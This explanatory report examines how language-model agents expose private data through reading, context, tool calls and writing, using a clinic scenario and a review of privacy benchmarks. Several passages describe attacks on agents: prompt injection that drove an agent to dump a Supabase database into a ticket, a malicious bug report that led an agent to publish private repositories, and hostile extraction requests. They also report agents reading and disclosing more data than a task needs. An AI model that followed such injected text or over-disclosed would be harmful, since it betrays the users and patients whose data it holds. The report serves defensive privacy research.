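# Data exposure channels of language-model agents: reading, writing, tool calls and context

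## What a language-model agent is and when it exposes data

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task by operating other software. The model picks an action, the program around it performs it, and the model receives the result before picking the next one. People use agents to edit code, search company files, answer customers and manage calendars. Much of the data is personal or confidential. The agent reads records, keeps them available while it works, sends parts of them to outside services, and writes messages and files. Each of these is a channel through which data moves. A channel exposes data when it lets someone observe it who could not before.

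Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an agent broadly as any AI system that uses language models to meet a goal (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 2026). The *Agent SDK overview* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it more narrowly as an application that plans its own steps and calls tools that read files, run commands or edit code. The narrower definition suits the study of data exposure better, because most of the private data enters through tools and much of it leaves through them. Without tools, the model suggests a list of steps, and a person has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026).

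### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the computer and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and its arguments (the values the tool will use). In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model requests a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's text to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The process repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

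Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude, so the design is not peculiar to one company.

The model emits text and the harness acts on it, so the model has no direct access to the disk or the network. The context window holds the material the model receives for one step, and it has a maximum size. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, so a file that enters at the second step is sent again at every later step until the harness shortens the history. Bolin justifies resending everything on privacy grounds, because the alternative would require OpenAI to store the conversation, which conflicts with some customers' zero-retention terms.

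### Tools, services and who runs them

An agent's tools can come from several sources, as they do in Codex. Its shell tool runs commands on the user's own machine, inside a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. OpenAI's servers provide its web search. Users can add other tools, such as a weather service, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover these, so they have to enforce their own limits. Consumer assistants offer similar tools called connectors, which link the assistant to a user's outside accounts and files. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) point out in *Position* that data from connectors is often scattered, and that users must delete it by hand to remove it fully.

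Many added tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to services that Anthropic introduced in 2024. When its maintainers released the July 2026 version, they put downloads of the main developer kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The MCP documentation describes three roles. The host is the application the user works with, and it contains the harness. A server offers a service's data and functions, and may run on the same machine or remotely. A client passes messages between the host and a server, with one client for each server. In the maintainers' sample call to a search tool, the request contains the tool's name, the single argument "otters", and the name and version of the calling application.

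By design, an MCP server cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This protection is partial because the model writes the tool-call arguments, and whatever it puts there reaches the server. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) states that permission to hold data in context does not imply permission to pass it to a third party in a tool call. The history also leaves the host if the model runs at another company, because the host sends it there at every step.

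The usual arrangement looks like this:

| Part | Where it usually runs | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A data centre, reached over the internet | The model provider |
| Harness | The user's computer or an organisation's server | The user or the organisation |
| Local tools | The same machine as the harness | The user or the organisation |
| Remote services | The service company's servers | The service company |

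There are exceptions. Anthropic also sells a version in which it runs the harness itself, with the working files either in its own cloud or on the customer's infrastructure. Conversely, an organisation could keep the context in-house by connecting Codex to a model on its own machines, because Codex accepts any model server that follows the same interface.

### A clinic's assistant

The rest of the discussion uses one example. A patient asks a clinic to move an appointment, and a member of staff asks the clinic's AI assistant to change the booking and tell the physiotherapist, who works at a separate practice. The clinic runs the harness on its own server, and an outside provider hosts the model. The assistant has separate tools for opening patient records, changing bookings in a calendar hosted by another company, and sending email.

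The patient's record has ten fields: name, appointment time, date of birth, home address, phone number, insurance number, diagnosis, medication, a note about past depression, and next of kin. The task needs the name and the appointment time.

### From reach to harm

Data can stand at four different stages in such a case, and discussions of "exposed" data often run them together.

*Reach* is the data an agent's permissions allow it to read, whether or not it reads it. The clinic's assistant can open every patient's record. Job roles alone limit reach poorly. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic clinic with 24 people and 105 documents and worked out who should be able to see what. In 235 pairings of person and document, the person had a suitable role and a recorded tie to the patient. A check on roles alone would also have allowed another 367, in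 which the role was suitable but the patient was somebody else's. Regulators have begun to treat reach as a separate issue. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, says organisations should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. Some of the people it consulted favoured broader access at the outset, arguing that context helps an agent perform better.

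*Acquisition* is data entering the agent's context. The assistant opens this patient's record, and the tool returns all ten fields because it cannot return fewer.

Data is *exposed* when a recipient, which can be a person, an organisation or a separate agent, becomes able to observe it. For example, if an assistant includes a diagnosis in an email to a physiotherapist, it has exposed the diagnosis even if the physiotherapist never opens the email, because the physiotherapist could read it.

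*Harm* is what the patient suffers. The note about depression reaches an employer, who passes the patient over for promotion.

Each step along this path requires a further event, which may never happen. Most records the assistant can access stay unread because no task requires them. Acquired data stays unexposed if nobody new can see it, as when the clinic runs the model on its own machines and the assistant's messages leave the data out. With a hosted model, acquisition and exposure happen almost together, because the harness sends the tool's result to the provider in the next prompt.

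The amount of data exposed is a poor measure of harm, because harm depends on what recipients do with the data. Mireshghallah and Li report that in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database of the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to the public, with over a million log lines that included chat histories and secret keys. That exposure was very large, whether or not harm followed. They also show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. This is a tiny disclosure, but websites use such details for password recovery, so a thief could use the name to take over an account.

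A case involving the database service Supabase included all of the first three stages. A malicious user tricked an agent by prompt injection (text that a model follows as if its own user had written it). The agent, whose account had sweeping database privileges, read private data and wrote it back into a ticket, which in effect exposed the entire database.

The surest control is to keep data from reaching the assistant, because it cannot disclose a record it never received. Thornton and colleagues build their system on this idea. Inference weakens the guarantee somewhat. The ICO warns that agents can derive new personal information from the data they hold. For example, a list of medicines may reveal a diagnosis that the clinic withheld.

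### Two standards for judging a flow

Some tasks require an agent to expose data. To reschedule an appointment, for example, it has to tell the physiotherapist the new time. Deciding which exposures are acceptable requires a standard, and work on agents mainly uses two.

Contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives its five parameters in plain terms:

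- the sender, who starts the flow
- the recipient, who obtains the information
- the subject, whose information it is
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the flow may happen, such as consent, legal duty or professional confidence

Changing any one of them can change the verdict. The test material in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) includes a coworker who knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition. The versions differ only in who asks the coworker about it: a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger, or a journalist. Most readers will immediately see a difference between these cases, even though Jordan has given permission to share in all of them.

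The theory's weakness is that it depends on a norm it doesn't supply. Thornton and colleagues observe that US health privacy law may limit who sees a clinical record without settling which nurse in a clinic should see a particular patient's. The norm is even harder to determine for new practices, which arguably include sending records to a company that hosts a language model. For such cases, Nissenbaum advises weighing the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

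Data minimisation is a narrower test of whether data is necessary for the purpose, and it is also a legal requirement. Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose wording UK law shares, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The ICO takes this to mean that an organisation should work out the minimum data it needs and hold no more. Article 25 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires organisations to design minimisation into their systems, which must by default process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to the amount collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and who can get access.

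US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, include a similar principle. According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, clinics, insurers and similar bodies must take reasonable steps to limit the health information they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The rule has exceptions, including disclosures to a health care provider for treatment.

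If the assistant attaches the patient's full record to its email, the flow may well be acceptable under contextual integrity, given a norm that clinicians treating the same patient share records in confidence. It fails the GDPR's test because the email's purpose was to announce a new time, and eight of the ten fields are unnecessary for that. The American rule is closer to contextual integrity here. HHS's *Minimum Necessary* confirms that a provider may disclose a complete medical record for a purpose such as treatment. One could argue that a scheduling notice is not treatment, in which case the minimum-necessary limit would apply. HHS explains elsewhere that the limit does apply to uses of the record for treatment inside the clinic, although the clinic has wide discretion and may let its staff see entire records.

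The standards can also conflict in the opposite direction. If an employer calls to ask whether a patient was at the clinic on Tuesday, answering "yes" discloses the least information that could serve the employer's purpose. This satisfies minimisation but breaches medical confidentiality. How strictly minimisation limits disclosure depends on how narrowly the purpose is defined, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) criticises companies for defining purposes as broadly as "improving services". It proposes measuring necessity against the task the user authorised.

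*The Claws in Plain Sight* requires each disclosure to be both appropriate for its recipient and necessary for the user's task. This is the safer test for an agent, but it is not easy to apply because requests in everyday language seldom list the data they require. For example, "tell the physiotherapist" could be read to include a reason for the change. The two necessary fields in the clinic case are a stipulation. In practice, somebody has to judge what is necessary, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* counts this among the unsolved problems of data minimisation for agents.

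### Why research came late to agents

Privacy researchers spent most of the past decade on other problems. Mireshghallah and Li collected 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and had a language model, GPT-4.1, sort them by the kind of incident they could help to identify or prevent. Training-data leakage, in which a model repeats text from its training data, accounted for 48.4 percent. Another 43.6 percent concerned direct chat exposure, in which stored conversations come out through a breach, a court order or a provider's own policies. Together that makes 92 percent. Leakage through agents and their context, the category closest to the channels of an agent at work, had 2.0 percent, or about 26 papers. (The pair use "leakage" for accidents and attacks alike, whether or not anyone broke a stated rule.)

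The 2.0 percent share is low partly because most of the period predates language-model agents. The chat category also includes federated learning and computing on encrypted data, techniques that keep raw data away from a central server and that researchers developed for much more than chatbots. The check on the sorting used a sample of 50 papers, in which a 2 percent category would appear about once. The 2.0 percent is therefore a rough number, but the broad imbalance is too large for these problems to overturn.

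Mireshghallah and Li attribute the imbalance to the well-established research communities around particular techniques. Mireshghallah also told Help Net Security (*Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way*) that technologists often dismiss privacy work involving human behaviour as non-technical, and that AI researchers rarely read the neighbouring fields. There is also a technical reason. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, notes that the field's older tools, such as access control, were made for data at rest and one-off releases, whereas an agent discloses data over many steps while working on live records. Research on agents has picked up quickly in 2026, but it has no settled vocabulary yet, and papers divide the channels in different ways.

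## How the channels are defined and told apart

An agent's data moves through four channels: reading, the context window, tool calls and writing. They differ in which data moves and who can then observe it.

*Reading* brings data into the agent's context from a file, a database, a web page, another agent's message or the user's request. It doesn't necessarily let outsiders see anything they couldn't already see.

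*The context window* holds what the agent has read, and whoever runs the model can observe it. Stored memory, which an agent saves during one task and retrieves in another, belongs with the context window because both hold data between steps.

*Tool calls* send arguments to a service. The company that hosts the clinic's calendar receives the patient's name, the new time, and anything else the model puts into the booking.

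*Writing* produces something that has an addressee, such as the email to the physiotherapist, or that somebody may find later, such as a log file on the clinic's server. The log file has no addressee, but an administrator can open it next month.

One action can use two channels. The assistant sends its email by calling a tool, so the email company can observe the call's arguments and the physiotherapist can observe the message. An auditor who recorded only "email sent" would miss one of the two recipients.

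| Channel | Direction | Typical recipients | How long the data lasts | What an auditor would have to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Into the agent | None from the reading alone | Until the harness drops it from the context | What the source returned, and which parts the task needed |
| Context window and memory | Held, and sent to the model at each step | The model provider; anyone who can open the harness's records | One task for context, many tasks for memory, plus any copies the provider keeps | The full prompt at each step, and who ran the model |
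| Tool calls | Out to a service | The tool's operator | As long as the operator keeps its records | The exact arguments, and who operates the tool |
| Writing | Out to a person, an agent or a storage place | Addressees; anyone who can open the file or log | Until somebody deletes every copy | The content, the addressees, and who has access at the destination |

Published schemes cut the same activity up differently, depending on what their designers wanted to find.

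### Dividing by place in the system

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a privacy benchmark for systems of several cooperating agents, lists seven channels. Each is a point in the software where a monitor can capture data.

| Channel in the benchmark | What it carries | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The reply to the user | Writing |
| Inter-agent messages | Instructions and results that agents exchange | Writing for the sender, reading for the receiver |
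| Tool input | Arguments sent to a tool | Tool calls |
| Tool output | Results the tool returns | Reading |
| Shared memory | Information that agents keep and share | Context window and memory |
| Logs | Records of the system's activity | Writing |
| Artifacts | Generated files and stored records | Writing |

The list suits an engineer deciding where to install monitors. But it omits the prompt sent to the model provider, so a trace of the clinic's assistant would look the same whether the clinic ran the model itself or rented it.

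El Yagoubi and colleagues also call inter-agent messages and shared memory "internal" and the other five channels "external", because they see those five as crossing the system's boundary. The labels are loose, since a log may never leave the operator's server and a tool's output comes in rather than going out. In practice, the grouping reflects existing defences, which partly cover the external channels and barely cover the internal ones.

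Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reuse the seven channels and find that only inter-agent messages and reads of shared memory identify a recipient. On the others, a log shows which value appeared but not who could see it, so an auditor has to find that out separately.

Their experiment shows that counting exposures by channel alone can hide the effect of adding agents. They ran 485 scenarios with different arrangements of agents, from a pair up to groups of ten. The rate at which protected information appeared on a channel stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 percent. But the rate at which it reached an agent that was present only because the arrangement had grown rose from 0 to 52.2 percent. The zero is true by definition, since a pair has no added agents.

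In a related approach, *The dark side of autonomous intelligence* (2026) sorts the leaks described in 18 earlier studies by component into five groups: memory, tools, planning, communication between agents, and feedback loops, in which an agent reuses its earlier results. These groups seem to overlap, since a leak in which an assistant saves a diagnosis and repeats it in a later task belongs to both memory and the feedback loop. The paper argues that they do not overlap, because each corresponds to a separate part of the architecture. Dividing leaks by component helps a developer find the code to fix, but does little to identify who received the leaked information.

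### Dividing by step in the task

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) traces data through a task with a Privacy Flow Graph. The graph has four kinds of participant: the user, the agent, its tools, and the people who receive its output. Each arrow is one transfer of information, labelled with the five parameters of contextual integrity, so a grader can judge each transfer separately. A task has four kinds of step: the user's instruction, the agent's query to a tool, the tool's response, and the agent's output.

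In the paper's example, a fictional user called Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick. The assistant consults her calendar, contacts and email. It finds the manager's contact details, which it needs, but the calendar also returns fertility appointments and the mailbox returns messages about IVF. The graph separates three faults that an agent or its tools can commit:

- *Over-query*: the agent asks a tool for more than the task requires.
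- *Over-return*: the tool sends back more than the task requires.
- *Over-disclosure*: the agent passes unneeded information to a recipient.

An over-return is unneeded acquisition, and an over-disclosure is normally over-exposure. An over-query can be both. Asking for a whole month of appointments retrieves too much data, while a search for "IVF appointment" also exposes information to the calendar's operator.

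The benchmark has 62 scenarios, all about Emma, in eight areas including medicine, finance, employment and law. Ngong and colleagues filled her applications with routine and sensitive material, and placed the sensitive items where a careless agent would come across them. For each scenario, they marked which items were appropriate and what would count as a violation at each step. Most tasks require two or three applications. The agents under test choose their own actions, whereas the earlier benchmark PrivacyLens supplies the sequence of actions in advance and annotates only the output.

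The team tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models completed 63 to 79 percent of the tasks. Their final outputs disclosed inappropriate information in 24 to 40 percent of scenarios, but the team found at least one violation in 82 to 94 percent when it examined the whole task. GPT-4o-mini had both the highest completion rate and the highest rate of disclosure in its output, which suggests some tension between completing tasks and avoiding inappropriate disclosure, although one model is weak evidence.

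Most violations began in the user's instructions or the tools' responses. A smaller share began in the agents' queries, and comparatively few began in the output. Many disclosures in final outputs could be traced to a broad query or an excessive tool response.

Ngong and colleagues wrote Emma's instructions, so any excess information in an instruction comes from the test rather than the model. They also planted the sensitive items. The overall rate of 82 to 94 percent therefore measures how often something goes wrong in an environment built to make it possible, and the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

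The number of violations found also depends on the grading method. A language model that judged each transfer found far more violations than a keyword search did: 82 percent against 53 for GPT-5, and 94 against 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ngong and colleagues attribute the difference to context that keywords miss. Some of it may come from an over-strict judge, and they report no comparison with human graders. But even the keyword figures are well above the 24 to 40 percent for final outputs, so either grading method supports the main finding that checking only the output misses most of the unneeded data an agent handles.

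The graph treats the agent as the recipient of a tool's response and leaves out the company that runs the model. All seven models were commercial, so if the team used them in the normal way, OpenAI or Anthropic also received the data in every over-return.

### Dividing by what an outsider can recover

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, begin with an outsider who can send requests to an agent and see only what it makes visible. They ask how much of the agent's private data this person can recover. Their framework, CIPL (Channel Inversion for Privacy Leakage), describes any agent as a series of stages:

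*S* → *z* → *x* → *y* → *o* → *V*

*S* is the sensitive source, such as a memory store or a set of documents. *Selection* picks the content *z* for a particular request. *Assembly* places *z* in the context, giving *x*. *Execution* runs the agent and produces *y*. *Observation* yields *o*, the part of the result the outsider can see, which might be an answer, a tool's arguments or a tool's result. *Extraction* turns *o* into a set of recovered items, *V*.

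For each attempt, the researchers compare *U*, the set of items the agent selected, with *V*. They report two main rates:

- *Any extraction*: the share of attempts in which *V* contains at least one item.
- *Complete extraction*: the share in which *V* contains everything in *U*.

If an agent selects four patient notes and the outsider recovers one, the attempt counts towards the first rate but not the second. The paper calls the selected items "internal exposure" (acquisition in this report) and the recovered items "external leakage" (exposure in this report).

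Huang and colleagues built four test agents, two that used stored memory, one that retrieved documents, and one that called tools. They ran them with five models, sending 30 hostile requests per run and repeating each run five times. They tested the tool agent once with the outsider seeing the arguments of the call and once with the outsider seeing the result that the agent repeated. The ranges below cover the five models.

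| What the outsider tried to recover | Any extraction | Complete extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory (both agents) | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Data in tool arguments | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Data in tool results | 37–100% | 36–100% |

Every model disclosed everything selected from memory. Document retrieval usually exposed some data but rarely all of it. Disclosure through tools depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek disclosed data in nearly every attempt, while the two MiniMax models did so in between a quarter and two fifths of attempts.

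These rates come from attacks. When the researchers kept the tool task but removed the wording that asked for private data, the rate of any extraction fell to 7 percent or less for every model, and to zero in five of ten tests. An agent can therefore have a channel that an attacker could exploit, yet disclose almost nothing through it in normal use.

Selecting more data did not consistently increase leakage. When the document agent retrieved four documents per request instead of two, one MiniMax model disclosed something every time, but its complete extraction rate fell from 21 to 6 percent. Part of that drop occurred because a larger set is harder to recover in full.

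Exact matching also misses private information that the agent has reworded. The researchers read 200 outputs by hand and found useful private information in 100 of them, including 12 that automatic matching had missed for this reason.

The ranking of memory, documents and tools may not carry over to other systems. The document and tool agents drew on only five items each, compared with 200 for the memory agents. Three unrelated models also scored exactly 80 percent on document retrieval, with no variation between runs, which suggests that the fixed set of requests largely determined the result. Separating selection from observation is more widely useful, because the same stored note may be safe in one product and recoverable in another that shows users the results of tool calls.

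### Dividing by where the data lives

*Agents That Know Too Much*, the survey by Nada Lahjouji and Ashwin Gerard Colaco, organises the field around the places an agent finds or puts data, which it calls data surfaces. There are six:

- databases, where even the names of tables and columns can reveal what an organisation records about people
- files, which usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open one can read all of it
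- document collections that the agent searches by similarity of meaning
- tools and outside services
- the agent's memory
- messages between agents

The survey separates surfaces by their access rules and typical way of leaking, not by storage format, so a database table and a spreadsheet with the same contents count as two surfaces. A document collection can leak through the passages it returns, the numerical codes that represent them, and the search scores, which can show that a particular document exists.

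For each surface, Lahjouji and Colaco consider six outcomes. An agent can state private data in its answer, reveal it in an intermediate step, reveal a database's structure, allow someone to infer a fact, disclose something through a combination of individually harmless releases, or send data in breach of a policy or someone's consent. Lahjouji and Colaco separate the outcome from its trigger. For example, an assistant might email a diagnosis to the wrong person because it misjudged the request or because a web page contained a hidden instruction, but the outcome is the same in both cases.

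Their rating of disclosure through combined releases as rare on the tools surface looks too low. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), which describes a system for trimming tool calls, lists this as one of five main threats, because an observer who sees several calls from one session can join the fragments into a profile of the user. A company that operates several of the tools would be able to see those calls.

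Sorting channels by surface helps an organisation decide where to put its controls, but it doesn't identify who can observe the data. When the clinic's assistant reads a row from the patient database, the surface is the same whether the model runs on site or at another company. Lahjouji and Colaco separately distinguish observers who see only the final answer from those who can see queries, tool arguments and other intermediate material. They also found no benchmark that tests one agent across all its surfaces under a single privacy policy, so comparing surfaces requires combining results from unrelated experiments.

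### Actions that fit more than one channel

Several everyday actions seem to belong to two channels at once. Asking which recipient learns what resolves most of these cases.

An auditor should record a web search, or any other request for information, as both reading and a tool call. In an example from Li and Xu, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the hospital's full name and address to a weather service, which needs only the city. Receiving the forecast is reading, because the agent acquires information. Sending the request is a tool call, because the weather service learns that the user probably has an appointment at a cancer hospital.

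The seriousness of the disclosure depends on who runs the tool. Li and Xu's scoring formula gives unneeded data a weight of 0.2 if the tool runs on the user's device, 0.5 if it runs remotely at the same provider, 0.8 if it belongs to an outside company under a data-processing contract, and 1.0 if there is no contract. The exact weights are a matter of judgement, but their order is reasonable.

A system that classes web search as reading can miss data disclosed in the search query. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a filter that divides an agent's functions into read, write and share. Read functions run immediately, and the filter examines only what they return, so a web search classed as a read function would send its query unchecked. For both write and share functions, the filter checks the destination. It allows data to go to trusted parties, blocks it from going to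 untrusted ones, and refers unknown ones to the data's owner. The distinction between writing and sharing therefore hardly matters once the filter has identified the destination.

A search can reveal private information even when the query contains none of it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examined the code and behaviour of four agents, including OpenAI's Codex. All four used private information in their context to help choose their next step on the web. Someone who can watch the sequence of steps may therefore be able to infer some of that information.

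A tool's result is confusing to classify because it is the tool's output and the agent's input. It helps to define every direction from the agent's side, so that receiving a result counts as reading. When a records system returns a patient's record, its operator learns nothing new because it already had the record. If the model is hosted, the model provider learns something one step later, when the agent sends the record to the model.

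Saving a file is a write, but the file may be read later, and the people who can open it may have changed by then. Suppose the assistant saves a summary of the patient's record in January, in a folder that only the practice manager can open. In March the manager shares the folder with a contractor. The summary is exposed to the contractor from March, although the agent did nothing that month. The agent may also read the file again itself. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that private memory can leak from one user or session to another when the system does not enforce limits on who may use it. It also points out that a deletion request may reach only some copies. An auditor therefore needs the date of the save, every later change in access, and every later read.

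Context stores data, and storing data does not by itself expose it. The patient's diagnosis is exposed when the first prompt containing it reaches the model provider. Later prompts repeat the diagnosis and may create more copies, but they add no recipient unless the clinic changes provider. Lahjouji and Colaco encounter the same problem with memory and inter-agent messages, which they describe as both storing and transporting data.

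The question is harder to answer when a recipient can guess a fact they were not told. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) defines a privacy failure much as this report does, as a fact reaching a recipient outside the set allowed to have it. It identifies three ways this happens. The agent may state the fact or give too much detail, use a place with a wider audience than intended (such as a group thread or a calendar description), or leave the fact out but include enough for the recipient to deduce it. In the last case, what the physiotherapist learns depends on what they already know, which no log of the agent's activity contains.

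### Whether internal sharing counts

The schemes disagree most sharply about whether data has leaked when it moves between parts of the same system. For example, the clinic might split the work between two assistants. One opens the patient's record and passes all ten fields to the other, which changes the booking and sends the physiotherapist only the name and the new time.

The benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues counts a disclosure as leakage if the task did not need it, even when both agents belong to the same operator. They accept that such a disclosure is often only a breach of policy, not a breach of confidentiality, in which an unauthorised party obtains the data. Their best argument is that extra copies create risk before any outsider sees them. An attacker may take over the second agent, or its log may end up with a supplier, and the operator can prevent both problems by not passing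 on the eight unneeded fields.

They also appeal to the legal duty of minimisation, an argument that is stronger under the GDPR than under the looser American rules on internal uses. The benchmark's definitions are also inconsistent in strictness. The formal definition allows each channel to carry the few fields a task needs, while a summary of terms treats all protected data as unauthorised for internal sharing.

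*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for finding over-exposure, places the user and the components that work only on the user's behalf in one trust domain. It counts data as exposed only when a third party outside that domain can observe it, so reading alone would not count. The best reason for this definition is that an agent often has to read more than it sends. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to take the date and amount from a transaction record and send them to an auditor. The tool the assistant calls returns the entire record, including the card number. If reading the card number counted as exposure, an assistant that sent only the date and amount, as the user wanted, would be scored the same as one that also sent the card number to the auditor.

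I think Lin and colleagues draw the better line for measuring disclosure, provided that somebody checks who is inside the trust domain.

 

That check can change the answer in the clinic's case. If both assistants use the same provider's model and keep their logs in the same place, the handover gives no new person or company access to the medical record. If the second assistant uses another provider's model, that provider has received the record, even though both assistants work for the clinic. If the second assistant belongs to the calendar company, the record has crossed the trust boundary, which counts under both methods.

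The dispute is harder to follow because papers define exposure differently. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) reports "exposure" of 79.2 percent, meaning the share of its reference items that reached the agent's context. This is acquisition, and it may involve no outside recipient. El Yagoubi and colleagues use "exposure" for sensitive data that appears on an internal channel, while Lin and colleagues use "over-exposure" only for data that reaches a third party. Percentages from the three papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

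A study can avoid taking sides by recording the recipient of every transfer and its operator, and reporting internal and external transfers separately. Readers can then apply their own trust boundary. Knowing the recipient can also help a filter preserve authorised disclosures. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that alters protected data only when the next recipient has no authority to see it, and compared it with one that removes all the protected data it detects. Unauthorised disclosure was almost the same, at 29.25 percent with their filter and 28.3 percent with blanket removal. But their filter preserved 94.1 percent of authorised disclosures, compared with 20.5 percent for blanket removal.

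## Reading: what the agent takes in

An agent that uses a reading tool takes in at least the smallest amount of data the tool can return. The clinic's records tool can't return less than a whole record, however carefully the model words its request. When a tool can return less, the amount depends on what the model asks for.

Agents read by seven main routes:

| Route | Smallest amount one request can return | What tends to come with it |
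|---|---|---|
| Files | A range of lines if the tool supports it, otherwise the whole file | Other people's rows in a spreadsheet, comments, tracked changes |
| Shell output | Whatever the command prints, from one value to the contents of a disk | Passwords and keys stored among the settings |
| Database queries | One field of one record, if the tool accepts field names | All the other fields, if it does not |
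| Search and retrieval | One passage, at a length fixed when somebody built the index | Matching passages about other people |
| Mail and calendar connectors | One message or event; some services can return only headers or busy times | Quoted replies, attachments, notes, guest lists |
| Web pages | Usually the full text of the page | Readers' comments, and text hidden from human visitors |
| Screenshots | Usually one window or the whole screen | Open tabs, notifications, neighbouring records |

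An agent also reads its own stored memory, usually one saved note at a time.

How an agent looks up a fact can affect how much other data it takes in. The clinic's assistant could read an appointment time from one database field, or it could take a screenshot of the booking page, which also shows every other patient due that day. Cropping the image helps only if the harness can determine beforehand where on the screen the answer will be.

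Shell commands let an agent read the widest range of data. For example, programs receive many of their settings as environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to them, and developers often store passwords in them. On a Mac or Linux machine, one short command prints a single variable by name, or all of them if no name is given.

### Why agents can read more than they need

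An agent needs credentials to open most of these sources, and it usually uses a person's. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that coding agents inherit the credentials in the developer's environment, such as a login key for remote machines, an access token for GitHub (a site that hosts code), or a saved profile for a cloud service. In a 2025 case it describes, a malicious bug report in a public project led an agent to read private projects and publish their contents. The agent could reach them because one token covered every project the user could access.

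Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5 percent used OAuth, a standard for granting limited permissions that expire. A fixed key can also grant limited permissions, so these figures are better evidence of how agents log in than of how much they can read.

Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, cites research by the security vendor Nudge Security showing that agents staff build inside customer databases and project trackers also often run on employee credentials. The vendor benefits if the problem looks large, but the mechanism is simple. Employers give an account the access needed for a whole job, and an agent then uses that account for a ten-minute task. If the clinic's assistant works through a receptionist's account, it can open every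 record the receptionist can.

Add-ons such as skills further widen an agent's reach. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a particular kind of task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that once a user approves a skill, it keeps permission to read and write files and open network connections without further approval. They call the difference between what users approve and what a skill does the "consent gap". Their automated scan of 31,132 skills from two public marketplaces flagged 26.1 percent for at least one weakness. These weaknesses range from deliberate password theft to carelessness, such as requesting more file access than the skill needs, so the figure is not a count of malicious skills.

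The rest of the unneeded data comes from the tools themselves. A developer who writes one records tool for twenty different tasks has good reason to return the whole record, because every field will be needed by some task. Each task then also receives fields it doesn't need, a fault that Ngong and colleagues call over-return.

### Where file-exclusion settings stop

Administrators can try to limit what the AI reads by listing files it should ignore. GitHub offers this feature, called content exclusion, for its coding assistant, Copilot. Content exclusion began in the code editor, and for part of 2026 it covered none of Copilot's main agent tools. In April, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* warned that the command-line tool, the coding agent and the Agent mode in editors did not support it.

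That partly changed on 2 September, when GitHub announced in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) that the Copilot app and command-line tool now respect the lists for customers on the two business plans. The announcement does not mention Agent mode in editors, which GitHub's documentation still listed as unsupported in August. According to the documentation, Copilot may also use information about an excluded file if the editor supplies it indirectly. Administrators who rely on exclusion therefore have to check whether each product supports it, and recheck every few months.

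In March, a reply on Microsoft Tech Community, a forum run by GitHub's parent company, suggested the safer assumption that an agent working with a developer's permissions may be able to read any file the developer can. It also recommended keeping secrets out of the working folder. Its statement about the command-line tool is now out of date, but the assumption is still sound for any agent whose limits nobody has checked.

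### Measuring over-reading: PrivacyPeek

An agent that can read widely does not necessarily do so. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents read more than a task needs when nobody is attacking them and they could complete the task by reading less.

Their benchmark has 1,182 cases from 16 fields of work, including healthcare, finance, law and customer support. Each case gives the agent an ordinary request, a set of invented records and the same eight tools. Three tools fetch data, two list files or show their properties, and three write notes, send messages or export reports. The agent has at most six steps. The researchers wrote the templates, had GPT-4o expand them into full cases, ran ten automatic checks on each case and then reviewed it by hand.

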